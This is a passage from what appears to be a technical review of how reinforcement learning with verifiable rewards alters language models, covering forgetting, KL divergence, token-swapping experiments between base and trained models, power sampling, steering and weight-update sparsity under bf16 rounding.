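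The version with 4 billion weights averaged 59.3% accuracy with GRPO when it was tested on each task right after training on it. By the end of the sequence, the average had fallen to 48.5%. With GSPO, a related algorithm, it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, and with SFT from 62.8% to 40.3%. The models also lost some of the abilities they had before the sequence. Across 11 other benchmarks, the base model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but far more than in the single-task experiments.

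The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. The minimum KL is larger when the base model rarely succeeds, and unfamiliar tasks may also require new behavior. A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning preserved old behavior when the new target was nearby, but the model began to lose that behavior as the target moved further away. Each task in the sequence also starts from the previous task's final model, so drift can accumulate.

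Luo and colleagues also tried GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task's prompts. In the 4-billion-weight model, the penalty reduced the drop from 10.9 points to 6.5 and raised final accuracy. Across three model sizes, however, it consistently made the models learn the new tasks less well and did not consistently raise final accuracy.

### When each direction of KL preserves old behavior

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL, from its training examples to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL, from the model to the best policy under that penalty. Researchers usually expect forward KL to preserve variety and reverse KL to concentrate on a few behaviors, so they expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

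Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why the opposite can happen. Bell curves on a line stand for old and new behavior. A model with only one curve has to move it from the old behavior to the new, and its overlap with the old behavior fell slightly more under reverse KL (by 0.70) than under forward KL (by 0.64). A model with two curves can use one for each behavior. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost unchanged, while forward KL also took probability from the first, reducing overlap with the old behavior by 0.12. The researchers consider the two-curve case more realistic because a language model has many behaviors.

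Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a more general version. Let the model give a share b of its probability to the old behavior. If the two behaviors do not overlap, SFT on new examples alone has a loss of

ln(1/(1 − b)) + KL(new examples ‖ model's version of the new behavior).

When the old behavior's share of the model's outputs, b, is 0.75, the first term adds 1.39 nats, and it disappears only at b = 0. SFT therefore removes the old behavior completely, even if the model already represents both behaviors perfectly. With reverse KL, the best value of b is the old behavior's share of the target.

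Much of this contrast arises because the theory gives reinforcement learning a target that includes the old behavior and SFT a target that leaves it out. If a fifth of the SFT examples show the old behavior, the model keeps a fifth of its probability on that behavior. The theory also has no prompts, so old and new behavior compete for the same probability. In a language model, cooking questions and algebra problems are different prompts, so learning algebra affects its answers about cooking only through shared weights.

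*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes forgetting to reverse KL and recommends a forward-KL penalty instead. This is compatible with the result about SFT, which also minimizes a forward divergence but averages it only over examples of the new task. The proposed penalty averages over the base model's own responses, so it keeps training the model on its old behavior.

### What training prompts leave unmeasured

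GRPO's KL penalty applies only to training prompts, but forgetting happens on other prompts. According to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), if a model has fully converged on an old task, the later increase in its loss on that task equals the expected KL between its old and new predictions. Luo and colleagues prove a related bound for rewards between 0 and 1: the average reward on an old task can change by at most √(D/2), where D is KL(old ‖ new) per response on that task's prompts. This limits the change to 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but places no restriction on it at 2 nats or more.

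Neither result uses the divergence on the new task. The forgetting law can therefore hold only if a model's outputs on the old prompts tend to shift when its outputs on the new prompts do, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why this would happen. A model could in principle respond to every training prompt exactly as before and still behave differently whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A low KL on mathematics problems gives no direct evidence about how a model behaves when it has a chance to deceive someone.

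Some tests suggest that reinforcement learning on a single task changes a model's behavior little on unrelated prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred a model's conversational answers to GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 41.6%. After training on Countdown, it scored 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT. However, in an *APO* (2025) run without a KL penalty, a model that handles images and text did better on reasoning for most of training but worse on general benchmarks.

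Averages over benchmarks can hide large changes. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's average loss of 6.4 points on outside benchmarks included a gain of 8.2 points on visual mathematics and a loss of 20.7 on questions about real-world scenes. Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's tone, methods or refusals change. Measuring KL on the other prompts would detect such changes. Luo and colleagues did this for the earlier tasks in their sequence, using text sampled from the model as it stood after each task. They also tested a method that discourages changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. It kept the KL on those tasks well below GSPO's, and its final accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO.

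## Experiments that swap tokens between the base and trained models

Researchers have compared base and trained models one token at a time to find out which tokens RLVR changes. They have then generated responses in which each model supplies some of the tokens, to test whether those changes improve the answers.

### Where the two models differ

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions of it. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets rewarded tokens gain more probability per step, and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The trained models answered problems from AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest. At every position in each response, the team gave the base model and the trained model the same preceding text and compared their next-token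 distributions.

The team compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages their KL divergences from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed the distributions at far more positions and by larger amounts.

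The measurement misses some changes because the team cut each distribution down to its most probable tokens, which together make up 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the measured divergence is zero, even if training raised that token's probability from 75% to 99%. The overall pattern held when the team used estimates of the full distributions.

On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, where the model settles on an approach. They shrank in the middle and grew slightly near the end, where the model formats the answer and stops. In single responses, however, large changes were scattered throughout. The word alone was a poor predictor of a large change. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, yet most occurrences of "the" hardly changed.

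RLVR mostly reweights tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% in only about 5% of these cases under DAPO, and in almost none under SimpleRL. The exceptions may still matter, since DAPO had more of them and also produced the stronger model.

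*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in four pairs of smaller models. The trained model's top token differed from the base model's at 1% to 4% of positions, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12%.

The Qwen team's companion paper, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), traces this pattern to the gradient. For a sampled token with probability p, the size of the gradient on the model's scores at that position is proportional to 1 − p. With the same advantage, a token at 10% gets a gradient 90 times as large as a token at 99%. Base models are confident about most tokens in a solution, so training has little effect on those tokens. When the team excluded just the least likely tokens from the training responses, the trained model's accuracy fell substantially.

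### Inserting tokens in both directions

To test whether the changed tokens cause the gain in accuracy, the Qwen team had one model write a response and measured its divergence from the other model at each token. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold, the other model supplied the next token, and the first model continued from the altered text. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

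| Training recipe | Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 (3.9%) | from 8.2% to over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base into RL | 29 (5.0%) | from 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL into base | 280 (7.8%) | from 8.2% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Base into RL | 173 (10.1%) | from 44.8% to under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to bring the base model up to the SimpleRL model's accuracy, or to make the SimpleRL model lose that accuracy. On AIME 2025, changing about 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. The base tokens that ruined the RL model's responses mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

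Part of this result is guaranteed. With a threshold of zero, every token that could differ would come from the other model, so the mixture would be equivalent to that model. In a similar test by Akgül and colleagues, both models always chose their top token, and the RL model's choice replaced the base model's wherever they disagreed. The mixture therefore produced the same output as the RL model, so its accuracy had to be the same.

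There is no guarantee that so few swaps will be enough, or that making only some of them will help. The Qwen team also tested stopping after a set number of swaps and letting the model that began the response finish it alone. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of RL tokens inserted into base responses, so no single token choice accounts for the gain, though even the first few made a measurable difference. Inserting base tokens into RL responses lowered accuracy just as steadily.

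Controls show that both the position and the token matter. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, replacing base tokens with RL tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly than doing so at selected positions. The best selection rule, which replaced base tokens that training had made much less likely, matched the RL model's accuracy by replacing about 10% of tokens. Rules based on divergence or on the base model's uncertainty had to replace more. Akgül and colleagues kept their selected positions but inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead of RL tokens, and accuracy was no better than the base model's.

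### What the later tokens add to the opening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) broke the gain down further in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior SFT, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training data. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem.

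Their decoder, RL-replace, needs no threshold. It writes each token as follows:

1. Both models read the same text and rank the possible next tokens.
2. If their top tokens agree, the decoder samples from the base model as usual.
3. If they disagree, it writes the RL model's top token.

About 4% of tokens came from the third step, and accuracy reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the RL gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). This test is more informative than the one in which both models always took their top token, because RL can also make a model more confident in a token that was already its first choice. RL-replace discards those changes and still recovers most of the gain, so they evidently contribute little to accuracy.

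RL-replace changed the first token of all 1,920 responses to "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. The researchers therefore tried starting the base model's responses with that word and letting the base model write the rest.

| What writes the response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% |
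| RL-replace | 18.44% |
| RL model | 19.32% |

The single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, perhaps partly by fixing the format. In 43% of responses, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat template instead of solving the problem. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

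The later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than half of the RL gain. Less than a third of that came from picking a top token instead of sampling, as the third row of the table shows, and the rest depended on using the RL model's choice.

One problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Factoring the expression gives two families of solutions. In one RL-replace response, the mixture counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's top token would then have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". The mixture continued, mostly with tokens from the base model, by checking for overlap. It found that (0, 0) was in both families and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while RL-replace solved it 10 times and the RL model 15 times.

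A "Wait" from the RL model does not always help. On a problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, it led to a justified doubt about whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes, but the response still placed them there and got the answer wrong.

Since the RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times, Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it by rule. Accuracy fell to 4.48% when they inserted it wherever the base model began a new section right after a formula. It was 6.25% when they inserted it wherever it was among the base model's top five candidates, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Inserting a pause helps only where there is something to check. Most of the replacements were much less conspicuous than "Wait". In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements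 were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re-".

These few edits nonetheless nearly doubled the average length of the response, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217 for RL-replace, close to the RL model's 6,504. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so the base model writes thousands of tokens that it would not otherwise have written. RL-replace also kept more of the base model's variety than the RL model did. With 256 attempts per problem, RL-replace solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%.

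The main result held for other models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, RL-replace recovered 107% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. The tests of openings and pauses covered only the 4B model.

### Sharpening the base model

If RL only favors responses that are already likely under the base model, a better way of sampling from that model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which needs no training or checker. It raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to one.

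Lowering the temperature raises the probability of each token to a power, whereas power sampling does this to the probability of the whole solution. Suppose a model starts with method A 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it starts with method B and then writes one of two equally likely solutions. With a power of 4, lowering the temperature cuts A's share to 16%, because B is the more likely first step. Power sampling raises A's share to 61%, because the single solution under A is more likely than either solution under B.

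Computing the rescaled probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their sampler writes a block of tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. It repeats this several times before adding the next block. On MATH-500, the sampler used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

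With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.6% under ordinary sampling, 74.8% under power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, while the GRPO model, trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. But lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 69.0%, so most of the gain over ordinary sampling did not require power sampling. GRPO lengthened responses only slightly in this comparison, from 600 tokens to 671.

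Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling against their own RL models, starting from a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain. On AIME it gave no consistent benefit:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.00% | 16.67% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.58% | 13.33% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
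| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.83% | 23.33% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

One reason may be that power sampling favors likely responses, whether or not they are correct. The base model in the earlier example solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by code 4%, and gives two wrong answers 60% and 30% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power cuts its success rate from 10% to about 0.01%. Sharpening helps on easy problems, where the most likely response is often right, but on hard problems that response is often wrong. The sampler also handled long responses poorly. On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

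Later work has mostly reduced the compute the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate the rewriting on positions where the base model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave 75.8% on MATH-500, only a point above Karan and Du's result. Neither group's main benchmarks include AIME, so a faster sampler may still fail there.

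### Steering the base model's reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) changed the base model's activations instead of replacing its tokens. They trained a small network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's responses into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. During generation, both models predicted the next token. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and had the base model generate the token.

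In four pairs of base and RL-trained models, steering only 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on three sets of mathematics problems. In four pairs where the model had instead been trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, steering recovered only about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches new kinds. The difference also appears where the two gains were similar in size. For Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500, RL had added 35 points and SFT 37, but steering recovered 60% of the RL gain and only 15% of the SFT gain.

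Steering with random vectors made the models worse than the base, and choosing categories at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%. The vectors therefore carry information about the type of reasoning step. But the 76% average overstates recovery for the larger models. For the 7B and 32B models, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain on the two harder sets. The base models may also have failed easy problems for causes unrelated to reasoning, since the 32B base model scored 69.5% on grade-school word problems, slightly below the 7B model's 71.5%.

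The method also depends a good deal on the RL model, which determines where to steer and which category to use. The researchers also trained the vectors and their strengths to predict the RL model's tokens. Success therefore shows that the base model can produce these reasoning steps when steered, but not that RL taught it only when to use them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the lower recovery after SFT could also mean that their vectors capture the changes from SFT poorly.

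A small study by Bangera and Gupta (2026), *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, is consistent with their view. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the activations of a model with a billion weights. The classifier did about equally well across 13 stages of RLVR. But training had raised the model's accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little internal change to find.

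### Whether sparse changes are small changes

Much of any solution is predictable from the preceding text, including the ends of words, repeated equations and standard phrases. Two quite different models would probably agree on most of these tokens given the same text. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless it exceeds the rate for other models. *Sparse but Critical* makes one such comparison, with SFT, and finds that RLVR leaves more tokens unchanged.

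Even so, replacing 4% of tokens can move a model's outputs far from the base. RL-replace overrides the base model only with a token that the base model does not rank as most likely, so the base model gives that token a probability of at most one half. Each replacement therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence from the base. With roughly 250 replacements in an average response, the total is at least about 170 nats, or 0.03 nats per token. By comparison, making a model always solve a problem that it used to solve once in a million attempts requires only 13.8 nats. RL-replace as tested is much further from the base than the closest policy with the same accuracy, and many of its replacements may be unnecessary changes of wording.

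Small changes at the other positions can also add up. *Sparse but Critical* proves that if one model generates the text and a second model supplies the token wherever the KL divergence between them exceeds ε, the mixture's divergence from the second model is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. With ε at 0.01 nats and 3,000 such positions, the bound is 30 nats. The swapping experiments show that these remaining differences matter little for accuracy in mathematics, though they could affect other behavior.

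The 4% figure also doesn't include the work of choosing the tokens. RL-replace runs the complete RL model at every step, both to find where the two models disagree and to choose the token to use. The base model could help find these positions, since its own uncertainty ranks a strongly changed position above another position about 95% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues found no rule that picked the right token, and a short list of substitutions would not be enough. Their responses contained 83,710 different pairs of replaced and replacing tokens, and the 100 most common pairs made up only 17% of replacements.

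Learning to choose between tokens may still take little compute. Akgül and colleagues sampled a few hundred solutions from a base model, graded them, and trained the model only at positions where it had been uncertain, favoring tokens from correct solutions over those from wrong ones. Training used tens of problems and took minutes on one GPU, and on mathematics benchmarks the method matched or beat models trained with full RL. It uses no RL model and no fresh samples during training, but it does need graded answers, which RLVR also learns from.

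## How many weights change

The token-swapping experiments compare models only on the prompts the researchers chose. Weights can be compared without prompts, and developers of open models often publish checkpoints from before and after training. The first broad comparison suggested that reinforcement learning leaves most weights exactly as they were. Later work traced much of that result to how computers round and store weights.

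### Published checkpoints before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published models with their checkpoints from just before reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the stored weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained directly from a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86.0% of its weights. In the SFT stages the researchers examined, only 6% to 15% of weights stayed the same.

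The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in almost every matrix. The normalization layers were the exception and hardly changed. Within the same model family, a larger share of weights tended to stay unchanged in larger models.

The headline range includes models trained with methods other than RLVR. Only four of the ten models came from on-policy reinforcement learning, and these kept 68.5% to 86.0% of their weights unchanged. The other six came from methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair from a fixed dataset.

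The count also depends on the tolerance of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring stored values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test misses some real changes. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, and from 96.0% to 71.8% for the model at the top of the range.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

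Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. After a full training run, they marked every weight that had changed. They repeated the run from the starting model with the same data and settings, but froze every unmarked weight. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy method that also rewards intermediate steps.

The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. The retrained DPO model averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 40.3%. In the two PRIME models, 90.5% of the weights had the same value, as did 94.0% in the two DPO models.

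Much of that agreement is automatic, because unmarked weights keep their starting values in both runs. If the full PRIME run left 77% of weights unchanged, as in the published PRIME model, retraining matched it on only about 59% of the weights that changed. The accuracy results are stronger evidence that training only the marked weights is enough, although finding those weights required a full run first.

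Different runs from the same starting model also tend to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the weights that changed in both runs made up 59% of those changed in one run and 33% of those changed in the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

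Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else is 99.9% zeros and has full rank. They conclude that reinforcement learning changes few weights but is not restricted to a few directions.

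*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that counting the directions in an update reveals little, because random noise gets nearly the same score. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the update had 92% of the maximum rank by one such count, while noise had 99%. Stable rank, which divides the update's total energy by the energy in its strongest direction, was 1.3% of the maximum for the update and 34% for noise. This means the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce, so the near-full rank may have come largely from rounding.

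### Why rounding hides small changes

Training code commonly keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer updates a master copy in FP32, and the model runs on a bf16 copy, which developers usually publish. A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the weight.

For a weight of 0.015625, or 1/64, the next bf16 value up is 0.015747, a gap of 0.000122. The computer rounds to the nearest value, so the bf16 copy changes only when the master copy has risen by more than half the gap, which is 0.000061, or 1/256 of the weight. For other weights, the threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of their size.

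Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. At that rate, even if every step goes in the same direction, the bf16 copy in the example stays the same for about 20 steps and then jumps by the full gap. If the steps go up and down at random, the jump takes roughly 400 steps.

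Measurements fit this explanation. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which describes a system for sending updated weights between computers, reports that 1% to 2% of bf16 values change per step.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the FP32 and bf16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-weight model under five reinforcement learning setups. Between successive updates of the text-generating copy, over 99.4% of the FP32 master weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 values did. The table gives the paper's figures for GRPO, with the same weights rounded to different formats.

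| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

These figures cover single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the beginning and end of whole runs. Over a run, small steps can add up in the master copy until the bf16 value changes. Even so, according to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training entirely in FP32 removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

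Rounding can also produce sparsity without reinforcement learning. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, 77% to 98% of weights never changed. Those runs stored the weights only in bf16, so rounding erased small updates before they could add up. In later runs with FP32 weights, at most about 0.001% stayed the same.

### Recounting with exact equality

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a test that counts a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 value is identical. By this measure, RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The table shows some of the RLVR results.

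| Starting model | Trained model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu and colleagues' own DAPO run | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL | 91.7% |

The two lowest shares of unchanged weights come from ProRL, which trained a small model for an unusually long time. Other models trained from the same starting point kept more of their weights unchanged, which suggests that longer training changes more weights, although the data and algorithms also differed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% unchanged after an even longer run, but that figure comes from the looser test and a far larger model. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, the unchanged share fell quickly at first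 and then leveled off near 80%.

When a run starts from a bf16 checkpoint, a sparsity of 80% means that 80% of the weights count as unchanged because they ended within about 0.4% (1/256) of their starting values. If the model then runs in bf16, those weights are identical to the old ones, even though the optimizer adjusted their master copies throughout training.

### Training data, learning rate and optimizer

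Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the model already generates. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights did not change. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty appears to matter little, since GRPO left 69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. But some of these comparisons use published checkpoints, so the training data may not have been the only difference.

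Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on how many weights change. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with small gradients can still move by about the learning rate at every step. The small gradients that familiar data produces therefore can't alone explain why so few weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky predict, from the learning rate and the sizes of the weights alone, that 95% to 98% of bf16 values will stay the same at each step. Developers can't simply raise the rate, since training became unstable above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in a separate test, most of the sparsity disappeared.

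The number of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the standard version of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale gradients for each weight. When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics, AdamW changed 8.7% of the stored weights and SGD changed about 0.01%. Although AdamW changed several hundred times as many weights, the two models had almost the same average accuracy on six benchmarks, 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD.

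The same experiments suggest another reason why the total movement is small. In SFT, each new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the running average of earlier gradients (cosine similarity 0.997). In reinforcement learning, the two directions were essentially unrelated (−0.007). If successive steps are unrelated, many of them cancel out, leaving the weights closer to their starting values.

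### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues combine several of these factors in what they call the three-gate theory:

1. **KL anchor.** On-policy training changes the output distribution only slightly at each step, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. **Model geometry.** The structure of the pretrained weights steers each step away from the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, towards directions that affect the outputs less.
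3. **Precision.** Rounding to bf16 hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

The first gate relies on an approximation for small steps, KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. If the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, a step with a KL divergence of K is at most about √(2K/μ) long.

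For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues compared the strongest directions of each matrix before and after training. These directions rotated much less under RLVR than under SFT, and their strengths stayed nearly the same. They also trained each half of the weights separately. Training only the principal weights, their term for the half most closely tied to the strongest directions, gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all the weights.

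Another test rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. Two training runs from the original model changed many of the same weights. In the two altered layers, a run from the altered model overlapped with a run from the original only at chance level, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. Which weights visibly change therefore depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged as well as on the data.

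These results don't fully separate the effects of geometry from those of rounding. RLVR's visible changes are more common in small weights and less common in principal ones, but rounding alone would produce a similar pattern, because small weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding threshold and principal weights tend to be large. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small, so rounding could affect that result too. Maps of the FP32 changes would be a better test.

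Another problem is that the first gate, the KL anchor, is weakest in the directions that the second gate, the model's geometry, is supposed to favor. These directions hardly affect the outputs, so μ is small and the bound √(2K/μ) allows large changes.

### Low Fisher information

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, look for a property that could explain sparsity across different training methods. For each weight θᵢ, they consider

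Fᵢ = average, over the model's own responses y, of (∂ log π(y) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where π(y) is the probability of the response. A weight has low Fisher information if adjusting it slightly hardly changes the probabilities of what the model writes. Rewards play no part in the calculation.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the expected gradient for a weight is the average of two factors multiplied together: how far a response's reward is above or below the mean for its prompt, and the derivative of the response's log probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

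|gᵢ| ≤ √(average variance of the reward) × √Fᵢ.

A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the gradient cannot exceed half of √Fᵢ. In SFT, the first factor measures the mismatch between the training examples and the model's own distribution, and has no upper limit. If SFT trains on one fixed answer that the model gives a one-in-a-million probability, the factor is about 1,000. The bound helps explain why training on unfamiliar data can produce much larger gradients.

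Zhang and colleagues suggest that Fisher information is low because many weights affect all the plausible next tokens in a similar way. For example, a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally after "She drank a cup of" barely changes the choice between them. At the start of training, the average Fisher information per token was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary had been equally likely. It fell to 4% after 1,000 steps.

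They then tested whether Fisher information could identify useful weights before training. They estimated it from 800 responses by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR with all weights frozen except those with the highest Fisher information. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over four training runs. Before training, the model scored 22.7%.

| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher information | Random selection |
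|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |
| All | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Training only the selected 0.1% of weights recovered 85% of the gain from training all of them, while training a random 0.1% recovered almost none. This experiment chose the weights without a full training run, unlike the earlier retraining experiment.

The uneven distribution of Fisher information helps explain the result. The paper's averages imply that the top 0.1% of weights hold about 82% of the total. Small changes to these weights affect the model's outputs the most. Because every run used the same low learning rate, a random selection may have failed because its weights could not change the outputs enough in 1,000 steps. The experiment shows that training a few well-chosen weights can be enough, but it does not show that ordinary training works through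 those weights alone.

The bound also doesn't fully explain update sparsity. It applies to the expected gradient at a single step, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the total change also depends on noise, the optimizer and the learning rate. Since Adam rescales gradients, a weight with a small gradient may still move about as far as one with a large gradient.

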